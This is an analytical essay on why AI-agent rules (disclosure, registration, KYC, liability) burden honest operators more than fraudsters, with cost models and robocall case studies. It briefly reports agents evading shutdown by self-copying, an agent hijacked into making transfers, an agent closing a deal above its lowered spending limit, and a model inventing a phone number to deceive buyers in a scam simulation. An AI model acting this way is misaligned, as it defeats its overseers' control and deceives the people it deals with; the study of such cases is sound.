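# Asymmetric compliance in the governance of AI agents

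## What is asymmetric compliance, and which rules for AI agents raise the problem?

Asymmetric compliance occurs when the people who obey a rule are mainly those who would have done little harm without it. Rules for AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks such as phoning, buying or running code) are prone to this problem. For example, a travel firm with three employees might use an agent to phone hotels and book rooms. The agent says it is an AI at the start of every call, and the firm has entered it in a public register under the firm's name and address. A fraud ring uses much the same software to phone pensioners, posing as a bank clerk. Its agent doesn't say it is an AI and isn't registered. If the law requires both disclosure and registration, the firm has to pay fees, spend staff time on compliance and lose the occasional call when a hotel hangs up on a machine, while the ring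 ignores the law and has so far faced no penalty.

Whether that lasts depends on how others treat unregistered agents. If phone carriers refuse their calls, the ring has to fake a registration, steal one or find another way to reach its victims, all of which take some money or time. If nobody checks, the rule burdens only the travel firm.

Google demonstrated a real booking agent, Duplex, in May 2018. It phoned hairdressers and restaurants, using human-like "ums" and pauses. Lamo and Calo (2019) observed in *Regulating Bot Speech* that the receptionist was unlikely to know the caller was a machine unless Google said so.

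### The parties

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines an AI agent as a system that takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan and uses tools to carry it out, for example by sending an email, signing a contract, putting up a website or running code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, add the practical test that an agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. By this test, software that tries a second hotel when the first is full is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

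The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and directs it. A provider supplies something the operator needs, such as the model, computing power or a phone line. The receiving service is anyone or anything the agent deals with that can accept or refuse it, such as a website, a bank, a phone network or a pensioner who picks up the phone.

An adversary is an operator who intends harm or fraud. Casual adversaries have little skill or money, such as someone who uses an off-the-shelf agent to target a former partner's accounts. Commercial adversaries want profit at scale. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions an individual who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. Well-resourced adversaries are skilled groups and states, such as the Russian creators of the bots that spread disinformation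 during the 2016 US election.

An agent may also have no accountable operator, in which case a rule addressed to operators applies to nobody. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) discuss an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, but tracing might identify nobody if an AI without a human principal ran itself on poorly monitored computers. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen. An agent could copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that instances keep running after the organisation that deployed them believes it has switched them off.

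### Five kinds of rule

Disclosure rules require operators to make their agents reveal that they are not human, for instance at the start of a call or on a social media profile. The rules aim to prevent deception. A pensioner may trust an automated bank clerk partly because she thinks the voice is a person's, and a thousand automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular. Lamo and Calo discuss California's version, which covers marketing and election campaigning.

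Watermarking puts most of the duty on the model's provider, which has to build a machine-detectable signal into text, images or audio. It is meant to stop people from passing off synthetic material, such as a cloned voice, as genuine. Chan and colleagues note that a watermark could also identify whoever is behind the agent.

A registration rule requires an operator to enter its agent in a record that links the agent to a person or company with a legal address, so that someone can be held responsible for injuries the agent causes. Hadfield models this on the company register. Someone who sues a company does not have to track down its shareholders, because the state's record lists an address for delivering the papers. Some proposals also require services to check the register before they deal with an agent, which probably matters more than the register itself.

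Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which are familiar from banking, a company that sells model access, computing power or phone lines must establish who its customers are before or while it serves them. The aim is to deny adversaries anonymous access to tools they could use to do harm. An honest operator has to prove who it is, but the provider has to do the checking and turn people away.

Operator liability requires nothing in advance. After an agent causes harm, a court makes the operator pay, either for carelessness or, under strict liability, even without carelessness. This is meant to compensate victims and give operators a reason to take care. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, lists how to divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries as an open question of tort law. Hadfield points out that strict liability would need a law publicly tying every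 agent to an accountable person or business, so this rule depends partly on registration. It has little effect on operators who are unknown, beyond the courts' reach or without assets to pay (what lawyers call "judgment-proof").

### Four ways of not complying

The simplest way to avoid complying is to ignore the rule. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed consent and disclosure rules for AI-generated calls in 2024, USTelecom, a trade association of phone companies, predicted that bad actors would likely ignore them, according to Communications Daily's *Industry and Consumer Groups at Odds on Need for FCC's Proposed AI* (2024). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly concedes that California's law likely will not stop people who do not care whether their conduct is legal, such as foreign actors beyond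 US jurisdiction. Removing a mark that somebody else applied also belongs in this category. Chan and colleagues warn that users can strip metadata from content and potentially remove watermarks. All of this takes little effort as long as nobody checks for the missing consent, disclosure or mark.

Once somebody does check for compliance, an adversary may fake it. The fraud ring may register a shell company, or a hundred of them. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. This doesn't prove fraud, since one person can have good reasons to run many agents, but it suggests how badly a system that counts accounts could go wrong. Careless certifiers make false compliance easier. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and often did not check the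 policies it vouched for. Such a seal is most useful to sites that would otherwise have trouble looking honest, and Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

An adversary can also use someone else's credential, a checkable digital statement about who or what an agent, caller or sender is. The adversary can steal or rent the credential, or hijack the agent that holds it. Chan and colleagues describe attackers who manipulate an agent into making financial transfers on their behalf. If the ring did this to the travel firm's agent, the bank would see a properly registered agent and let the payment through, and investigators using the register would then trace the payment to the travel firm.

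Lastly, an adversary can move to a tool, provider or country that the rule does not cover, which is called displacement. Reid and colleagues observe that commercial agent platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Anyone can set up a self-hosted agent with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and can be run without the developer's supervision. Hadfield and colleagues expect similar displacement in finance, where an agent shut out of ordinary payment systems might turn to cryptocurrencies, which lack an identity layer and do not allow payments to be reversed. The rule may still do some good if the new route is slower or more expensive, or leads to fewer victims.

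### "Criminals do not obey laws"

The general objection to all such rules long predates computers. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Beccaria criticized laws against carrying arms as "disarming those only who are not disposed to commit the crime". He reasoned that people with the courage to break the most sacred laws will hardly respect a minor one that is easy to break. The passage often circulates under Thomas Jefferson's name because, according to Monticello, Jefferson copied it into a commonplace book.

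The philosopher Michael Huemer states the argument more carefully in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* (2016). He argues that we should judge a proposed law by whether it improves matters when the people most likely to follow it do so and the people most likely to break it break it, not by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. Someone ready to commit armed robbery is unlikely to be deterred by a misdemeanour, so a gun ban mostly disarms the innocent. Worse, their obedience helps the robber, who would rather meet an unarmed victim.

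Each step carries over to agents fairly well. Fraud is already a crime, and a fine for failing to register adds little to the risk the ring has accepted. The last step applies too, because if every honest agent announces itself, people may come to assume that a voice that doesn't is human, which helps the ring. Meanwhile, the rules burden honest people. Political consultants told the Federal Communications Commission that new disclaimers would cost them money for legal advice and data handling. Lamo and Calo worry that a person accused of running an illicit bot may have to reveal their identity to prove that they are human.

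Still, the claim that criminals will break a rule isn't enough to reject the rule, because the same claim would count equally against every law. Dennis Henigan, a former vice president of the Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence, calls it circular in The Daily Beast's *The 3 Worst Arguments Against Gun Control* (2016), since any law is by definition futile against people willing to disobey it. Murderers disobey the law against homicide, and nobody takes that as a reason to repeal it. The claim also overlooks people who might break the rule but can be deterred. Henigan cites a survey of imprisoned felons who had not carried a weapon during their crimes, in which 59% said one reason was that it was against the law. Because the question went only to those who had gone unarmed, we can't tell from the figure how many others the law failed to deter. But it does show that serious offenders sometimes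 respect a lesser law, which Beccaria thought implausible.

Huemer's version survives this objection because it is about the burden a rule places on innocent people. A register burdens the travel firm in a way that a ban on murder does not burden the innocent, so the register needs a benefit to justify it. But when applied to agents, the argument leaves out everyone who is neither an honest operator nor an adversary. Henigan's example is the Brady Act, which requires licensed gun dealers to run a background check and refuse the sale if it turns up a disqualifying record. The check depends on the dealer's respect for the law, not the buyer's. By Henigan's count, the checks had blocked more than two million prohibited purchases since 1994. Henigan grants that blocked buyers may get guns elsewhere, which is why he wants checks on all gun sales.

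It is therefore useful to ask what a rule lets others do to those who break it. A duty only to disclose gives them little to act on. Consumer Reports correctly told the Federal Communications Commission that people who hear a disclosure can end the call, but the pensioner hears none. She may get a remedy afterwards, if someone can find the ring. Registration gives others more to act on if they must check it. Hadfield wants to oblige anyone who transacts with an agent to verify its registration, much as employers must check that a recruit may work in the country. Revoking an agent's registration would then act as an "off-switch" on its economic value. Refusing to deal with unregistered agents works even where there is no operator to punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends the point to agents that replicate themselves, since every participant that refuses unregistered agents reduces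 the resources available to them.

This shifts the compliance problem onto those who check. A hotel that turns away unregistered agents loses bookings, so it may be tempted to accept them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes duties on both sides of a transaction, argues that penalties must be severe enough to overcome the incentive to deal anonymously. It also offers a lighter version that could cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Still, hotels and banks are easier to hold to a rule than a fraud ring is, because they have addresses and could lose their licences or business.

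### Rules with other aims

Plenty of harm from agents involves no adversary. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent has authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Instructions can also cause problems when nobody has made such a mistake. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asks what implicit limits apply to how an agent carries out a user's instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment within a few months.

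For cases like these, a register that shows whose agent it was and a liability rule that settles who bears the loss can be worth having even if criminals ignore both. Chan and colleagues also expect a commercial benefit, because people may be more willing to deal with an agent if a known person is responsible for it, just as identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who book a ride. A legislature can reasonably adopt a rule for these reasons, but it should then weigh the travel firm's costs against the accidents prevented and the business gained, not against frauds the rule could not be expected to stop.

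## How can one tell whether a rule raises an adversary's costs?

A fraud ring will keep going as long as fraud pays better than anything else its members could do. The economist Gary Becker turned this idea into the standard economic model of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The model assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. In this model, criminals have the same kinds of motive as everyone else but different benefits and costs. If an offence brings in Y dollars, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is as bad as losing f dollars, the expected gain is Y − pf. Y can include psychological rewards, so the model also covers someone who uses an agent to attack a former partner's accounts out of spite.

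Raising either the chance of conviction, p, or the fine, f, should reduce offences. A legislature can multiply a fine by ten by changing the law, but finding anonymous operators takes investigators and often the help of other countries. Doubling the fine while halving the chance of conviction leaves the expected gain from an offence unchanged, but offenders may not respond equally to the two changes. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think offenders respond more to the chance of conviction, and early estimates for seven serious crimes usually agreed. In the model, this happens when offenders like taking risks.

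### An adversary's profit

For an operator who contacts people in bulk, it helps to split the calculation into more parts:

Profit = (attempts × success rate × value per success) − fixed costs − (attempts × cost per attempt) − (chance of paying a penalty × amount of the penalty)

Suppose a ring sends 1,000,000 messages at $0.0005 each. One message in 100,000 succeeds, and each success brings in $200. The ring takes in $2,000, spends $500 and keeps $1,500.

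If the ring has to pay a $50 registration fee, its profit falls to $1,450. The fee matters even less to a ring that sends ten million messages, because it is a fixed cost. A $1,000,000 fine that the authorities collect from only one such campaign in 10,000 costs the ring $100 on average and leaves $1,400. Adding $0.002 to the cost of each message has a much larger effect, because the ring pays an extra $2,000 and loses $500. Blocking 90% of the messages also works. The ring then has one success instead of ten, so it takes in $200, still spends $500 and loses $300. It can't make up the loss by sending more messages, because each extra one loses money on average.

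Tiny costs per message matter because the ring's profit is only $0.0015 per message. Anything that adds more than that to the cost of a message, or blocks more than 75% of messages, wipes out the profit. The registration fee would have to exceed $1,500 to have the same effect, or the authorities would have to collect the million-dollar fine from more than 15 campaigns in 10,000.

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who prey on ordinary internet users have limited gains and real costs, and need techniques that stay profitable across a large population. This would explain why many possible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more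 than the information is worth.

The expected penalty is probably small for most online fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), a study of romance scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, cites an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. At that rate, a fine would have to exceed 2,000 times a perpetrator's gains to offset them on average, and a perpetrator whose assets courts can't reach wouldn't pay it anyway.

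The same four measures affect honest operators differently. A travel firm that makes 500 calls a year would pay $50 for the registration and $1 under the charge per message. A hospital that sends a million appointment reminders would pay $2,000 under the charge, as much as the ring, but would have no $200 successes to cover it. Anyone proposing email postage in the form of required computing work has to account for senders like the hospital.

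A fixed fee can also become a cost per message if someone cancels the registrations of misbehaving agents. If phone carriers do this after complaints, and a fraudulent registration lasts for 20,000 messages on average, the ring needs 50 registrations to send its million messages. Those cost $2,500, and the ring loses $1,000. The travel firm still pays $50 once, because nobody complains about it.

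Phone verification is an existing check with a market price for getting around it. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and sellers offer throwaway numbers that can receive the code. According to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), these typically cost less than 30 US cents, which the Cambridge lecturer Jon Roozenbeek calls "absolutely trivial". Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices from the same research of 8 cents for a Facebook verification, 10 cents for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. These prices measure adversary cost about as directly as one could hope, because they show what someone pays to get around the check cheaply.

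I would add that how trivial 30 cents is depends on how long the account survives.

Spread over 200 messages, the phone check costs $0.0015 per message, which would wipe out the hypothetical ring's profit, but over 10,000 messages the cost is negligible. The same check is therefore much more effective on a platform that bans fake accounts quickly.

### What changes when AI does the work

AI can lower the cost per attempt or raise the success rate. The table repeats the invented example, first with messages costing a tenth as much, then with the original cost but three times as many successes.

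| Measure | Original profit | Messages cost a tenth | Success rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $1,950 | $5,500 |
| $50 registration fee | $1,450 | $1,900 | $5,450 |
| $1,000,000 fine, collected once in 10,000 campaigns | $1,400 | $1,850 | $5,400 |
| $0.002 added per message | −$500 | −$50 | $3,500 |
| 90% of messages blocked | −$300 | $150 | $100 |

When messages are cheaper, the filter no longer stops the ring, because it worked by making the ring pay for messages that never arrived. It would now have to block more than 97.5% of messages to stop the ring. The charge per message still causes a small loss. If the success rate triples, none of the measures makes the campaign unprofitable, although the filter still removes nearly all of the profit.

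There is good evidence that costs per attempt have fallen. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a fraudulent email tailored to one person at $0.002 to $0.004. Conversation has become cheap too. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. The same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Generating both sides of the chat cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Real people may well be harder to fool than simulated buyers instructed to want the furniture. But even if each payment took a hundred times as much conversation, the cost would be $2.50, against an initial payment of at least $35.

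Squire notes that a working scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. If talking to victims costs almost nothing, these make up most of an adversary's remaining costs, so a rule that makes accounts or payment channels more expensive may have more effect than one aimed at the conversation.

The evidence is less clear for longer scams. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found that in one division of about 300 people, 87% did scripted chat work that AI could take over. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but insiders also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. A romance scam takes weeks of chat rather than three or four messages, so its AI costs are higher, though they have probably fallen since those interviews.

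Evidence on success rates is weaker. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with a human and an AI posing as a human, and each partner then asked them to install an app. The AI got 46% to comply and the humans 18%. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry figure that up to 54% of recipients click on a link in AI-written messages, compared with about 12% in traditional campaigns. A click does not always lead to a loss, so this ratio can't be used directly in the profit formula.

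*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave only limited useful information about committing fraud to users who made little effort to get around their safeguards. This is compatible with Squire's result, because a model that gives a fraudster little information may still save the wages of people who would otherwise talk to victims.

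### When a missing credential is a warning

Compliance burdens honest operators, but it can also help expose dishonest ones. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, 900 honest and 100 malicious, and a credential that receiving services can check. A service that meets an agent at random has a 10% chance of facing a malicious one.

If 450 of 900 honest agents and none of 100 malicious ones hold the credential, only 18% of the agents without it are malicious. A service that refuses by default, turning away every agent without a valid credential, would lose 450 honest customers to keep out 100 malicious ones. If 95% of the honest agents hold it, only 45 lack it, and the malicious share of agents without it rises to 69%. Refusal by default is then much more reasonable, even though the credential is no harder to fake.

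If 80% of the malicious agents also obtain the credential, 45 honest and 20 malicious agents are left without it, so the malicious share of that group drops to 31%. Of the 935 agents with the credential, 80 are malicious. That is 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% overall, so a service that relaxed its other checks for credentialed agents could end up worse off than if the credential didn't exist.

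A missing credential is a warning only to the extent that adversaries are less likely than honest operators to hold one. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 agents are malicious. If 95% of both groups held credentials, 10% of the agents without one would be malicious, the same share as among all agents, so the service would learn nothing from a missing credential. The warning is also weaker where adversaries are rare. If 95% of the honest agents and none of the malicious ones held credentials, 69% of the agents without one would be malicious, but that share would fall to 17% if the service had 10,000 agents and still only 100 were malicious.

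Huemer's complaint about laws that only the innocent obey is weaker here, because their obedience makes it easier to identify everyone else. But their obedience also puts pressure on honest operators who don't take part. In the 69% case, a service would have good reason to distrust the 45 honest agents without a credential, some of which may belong to hobbyists or small foreign firms that struggle with the paperwork.

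### Why the credential must cost the dishonest more

Whether adversaries obtain a credential depends on what it costs them and what they gain from it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes this kind of choice for job applicants whose productivity employers can't observe, with education as the signal. Education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive ones less.

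In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement nets 2 − y\*, which is less than 1 if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If education cost both groups y, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

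The example also shows how a requirement can be needlessly strict. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information but costs each of the more productive workers another 0.4. A credential for agents could have the same flaw if it kept adding paperwork for honest firms after adversaries had already given up.

A flat $50 fee fails Spence's condition because it costs the ring and the travel firm the same. It may even favour the ring, which can gain $1,500 from a registration, while the travel firm might avoid only a few lost bookings. Cancelling registrations after complaints makes the ring pay more, because it has to keep buying new ones while the travel firm can use one for years. Publishing a real name and address may also cost the ring more, because its victims would know whom to sue, but only if somebody checks that they are real.

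In Squire's experiment, one type of simulated buyer wanted some sign of a person they could trace, such as a phone number, before paying, but nobody checked that the number was real. These buyers paid in only 21% of the conversations in which a model played the seller, compared with 87–92% for the other types. But the model Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of its conversations with them and got paid in all 16. Asking for a number without checking it therefore burdens honest sellers more, because they lose some privacy by giving out a real number while dishonest sellers can make one up.

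### Displacement

Becker's model compares an offence with the offender's other options, some of which are also offences. A rule therefore can't cost an adversary more than switching to the best of those options would. Suppose the $0.002 charge applies only to domestic carriers, and a foreign carrier will deliver the ring's messages for an extra $0.0003 each. The ring switches carriers and still makes $1,200, which is $300 less than before. The domestic carriers would see all of the ring's traffic disappear and might report a complete success.

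Adversaries can sometimes switch models with almost no effort. In Squire's experiment, Grok 4.7 refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations, but eight of the other nine models played the role in almost all of theirs. Squire reached all ten models through the same intermediary, so a scammer turned away by one developer could probably carry on by selecting another model. A refusal by one developer does little to raise an adversary's costs unless most of the others refuse too.

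Displacement can be harder when an adversary needs local accounts, as the market in fake accounts shows. The University of Cambridge team that studied prices found that some fake accounts on messaging apps became more expensive in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Euronews (2025) explains that these apps display phone numbers, so people running influence campaigns have to register accounts locally, which increases demand. Prices showed no similar trend on Facebook or Instagram, where an account created cheaply in one country can target people in another. Stricter identity checks on SIM cards, which the researchers favour, would therefore probably do more against local WhatsApp accounts than against fake Facebook profiles, unless many countries adopted them.

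Adversaries can also switch to a different method. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids on scam compounds to make forced labour less viable and push the syndicates towards AI, which doesn't require a building full of workers. Raids would still be worthwhile for the people they free, but the number of compounds closed would be a poor measure of how much fraud the raids prevented. A better measure would be victims' total losses across every channel and method the adversary could move to.

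### Bots, bulk phishing and targeted attacks

A measure may stop one kind of adversary and only delay another. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer people, so has to find victims who are worth more than average.

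When someone signs in to an account from, say, a new country, Google may present a login challenge, which asks for further proof that they own the account. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a Google study from before the current generation of AI agents, measured how often these challenges stopped suspected hijackers. It examined about 350,000 challenges, nearly all from early 2018. Automated bots that tried stolen or guessed passwords accounted for 300,000 of them and bulk phishing for about 51,000. Targeted attacks accounted for only 453, so the figures for them are less certain. The table gives the share of challenges that the attackers failed to pass.

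| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| State the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |

Bots had no access to their victims' phones, and getting it would have taken effort for each account. Phishers could sometimes trick a victim into passing on a texted code. Targeted attackers did so more often because they had better tools and more time for each victim. The prompt on the phone worked better, perhaps because it showed the owner the device and location of the sign-in attempt. The rates are per challenge, and successful targeted attackers faced up to nine challenges, so a 76% rate doesn't mean that 76% of the accounts stayed safe.

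Phishers passed 55% of challenges that accepted a code sent to any phone, but only 4% of those that required the owner's phone. An adversary can rent phone numbers in bulk, but reaching a particular person's phone takes separate work for each victim. Similarly, an agent credential tied to a specific operator should be harder to obtain than one that only proves possession of some phone number or email address.

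Some attackers persisted because each success was valuable. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the findings, describes hackers for hire who charged about $750 to break into a single account and might keep trying for more than a month. A check that adds an hour's work would ruin a bot operator but not somebody earning $750. Hackers for hire also let a casual adversary with money but no skill buy a targeted attack.

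This protection also made it harder for honest users to log in. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Thomas and Moscicki report that 38% of users in one experiment did not have access to their phone when challenged. Google limited the burden by challenging only suspicious logins. A rule requiring every agent to carry a credential could not be applied so selectively.

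Even in 2018, the bot figures made the challenges look somewhat more effective than they were, because the sample contained only bots that Google could detect, and some of those may have been checking passwords without trying to pass the challenge. The figures are an even worse guide to AI agents. An agent that can talk a victim into reading out a code could do a targeted attacker's work at a cost closer to a bot's. Lower costs also make less valuable victims worth pursuing. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues describe drop people with little money early on, because building trust takes weeks of labour. They would have less reason to drop them if AI did the chatting.

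States and other well-resourced adversaries may not need a profit. The useful measure of a rule's effect on them is how much it reduces what they can achieve with a given budget, or how long it delays them.

### Three questions for any measure

The first question to ask about a measure is how much it adds to the adversary's costs once the adversary has found the cheapest way around it. The answer should specify the kind of adversary and whether the cost recurs with each attempt or victim. The second question is how much the measure adds to the honest operator's costs, including staff time and business lost when a receiving service wrongly refuses an agent. The third is who can act on a breach. This might be a court, a victim, or a gatekeeper, which is a third party such as a bank or phone carrier that can withhold a service the wrongdoer needs.

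The answer to the third question can determine the answer to the first. The hypothetical $50 register costs the ring nothing if nobody checks it, but it costs $2,500 per campaign if every carrier the ring could use refuses unregistered agents and cancels registrations after complaints.

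## Which measures against robocalls reduced the calls?

A robocall is a phone call dialed by software, usually to play a recorded message. Some are useful, such as a clinic's appointment reminder, but many are unwanted sales calls or frauds. Since 2003, US authorities have tried a do-not-call list, digital signatures on calls, a compulsory register of phone companies, large fines, and orders to cut off particular callers. Only a cut-off order was followed by a large measured drop in the calls it targeted, and the national total hardly changed.

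Robocalls are hard to stop partly because each one costs so little. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US phone network, told Congress in *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) that a domestic long-distance call cost 25 to 50 cents a minute fifty years ago, and carriers rounded up to the next full minute. Wholesale rates to US mobile phones are now below one cent a minute, and some carriers bill in six-second steps, so a call can cost less than a tenth of a cent if the person who answers hangs up within six seconds. Starting a carrier is also cheap. Many internet-based carriers run on rented servers with a virtual office and very few staff. The phone industry's investigators came across 275 new carriers in 2024.

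### The Do Not Call Registry

The Federal Trade Commission opened the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003. People add their phone numbers to the registry, and telemarketers must not make sales calls to those numbers without permission. Lawful telemarketers remove the registered numbers from their own call lists. If a company breaks the rule and calls someone more than once within 12 months, that person can sue, which is a real threat to a company that can be identified and has money to pay damages.

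The Do Not Call Registry did not stop the network around Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, which sold vehicle service contracts by passing them off as car warranties. According to the FCC (2023), the network made more than five billion robocalls to more than 500 million phone numbers in three months of 2021, or about ten calls per number. Many went to numbers on the Registry. Cox and Jones were already under lifetime bans on telemarketing, following lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission and the state of Texas, so the Registry was unlikely to deter them.

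The Registry gave nobody else a reason to stop them either. Carriers don't check the Registry before they connect a call, so it depends on callers choosing to obey it or on somebody finding them afterwards.

The do-not-call list still helps people who sign up, because companies that obey the law don't call them. It may also help them recognize fraud, since an unexpected sales call to a listed number is a warning sign, much like a missing credential. But the person who answers has to infer that the call may be fraudulent, and has to know that the law still lets charities, pollsters and political campaigns call.

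Complaints are a poor guide to how well the Registry works. The FCC received 97,677 complaints about Do Not Call violations in 2021, 57,917 in 2023 and 73,028 in 2024. These numbers depend on how many people still think complaining is worthwhile, and they leave out complaints to other agencies.

### How carriers sign a call

Fraudsters often "spoof" the number on the recipient's screen, for instance to make a call look as if it comes from a bank. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that required carriers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for digitally signing calls, by the middle of 2021 unless they qualified for an extension. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, describes how it works. Suppose a travel firm's agent phones a hotel:

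1. The travel firm's carrier considers what it knows about the firm and about the number the firm wants to display.
2. The carrier creates a small digital record that contains the number, the carrier's own name and a grade of A, B or C (an "attestation level"). It signs the record with a certificate that only approved carriers can obtain.
3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
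4. The hotel's carrier uses a public key to check the signature. It can then feed the result into the software that decides whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The grades depend on what the signing carrier knows.

| Level | Carrier put the call onto the network | Carrier knows its customer | Carrier has verified the customer's right to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
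| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Not necessarily | No | No |

Level C is typical of calls that arrive from abroad, where the signing carrier is only the point of entry.

The hotel's carrier learns who signed the call and how sure the signer claims to be about the number, but not whether the caller is honest. A fraud ring that rents a phone number through a shell company could qualify for level A, because it has the right to use that number. STIR/SHAKEN makes it harder to impersonate a bank by faking the bank's number, but a ring can still call from its own number and claim to be the bank.

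Signatures also get lost. The system works only on networks that use internet protocol, and some carriers still pass calls over older equipment that can't transmit signatures. A call that crosses even one such link loses its signature. A later carrier can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know who the caller is. Some calls go over these links because the route is cheaper. Others may be sent that way deliberately. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scam calls are routed over the old links to remove their signatures.

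Carriers can also lack the information that the grades require. A business may get its numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, which has no record of who owns the numbers. Or a caller may buy its service through a chain of resellers, so the carrier that puts the call onto the network has never dealt with the caller. Honest carriers disagree about how much evidence is enough in these cases, and dishonest carriers can use that disagreement to excuse improper grades.

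### What a level A signature is worth

The best recent figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software and so has an interest in showing that the problem persists. The FCC has used its data in earlier proposals. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) covers calls received by hundreds of carriers. In July, 54.3% of calls arrived with a signature, up from 38% in September 2025 and the highest share in more than five years of measurement.

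Almost half of calls are still unsigned, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that a caller is dishonest. A carrier that blocked all unsigned calls would block a great many honest callers whose signatures were lost in transit.

The grades help somewhat to distinguish robocalls from other calls. TransNexus identified 1.7% of level A calls as robocalls, compared with 5.2% at level B and 8.7% at level C, so a level C call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a level A call. But this difference doesn't justify blocking all level C calls, because the carrier would block more than ten other calls for every robocall it stopped.

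Level A is also much more common than the other grades, at 33.7% of all calls, so even a small percentage of level A calls is a lot of robocalls. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of about 57 robocalls with level A, 32 with level B and 70 with level C per 10,000 calls. More than a third of the signed robocalls therefore had level A, the best grade.

TransNexus found that the ten signing carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave the top grade, level A, to 98.6% of their calls. One would expect this from a credential that carriers award to their own paying customers. A careless carrier loses nothing by writing A instead of C, and an A makes the call less likely to be blocked. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, pointed out to the FCC that originating carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, regardless of its quality.

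Some of these grades are demonstrably false, because carriers gave level A to calls that displayed invalid numbers, which nobody can have a right to use. The FCC cites data on such calls from Transaction Network Services, another vendor. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8% of them, and smaller carriers gave it to 57%. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had level A or B.

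False grades have rarely had consequences. The Governance Authority, an industry body, decides which carriers may sign calls and can withdraw that permission. It told FCC staff that it had never permanently withdrawn permission on its own initiative, except from carriers that failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data. It did act after FCC enforcement. It also contacted some carriers about improper grades, but those carriers fixed the problem and kept or regained their permission. To get permission, a carrier needs a form on file, a company number and an entry in an FCC database. The FCC notes that nobody evaluates whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

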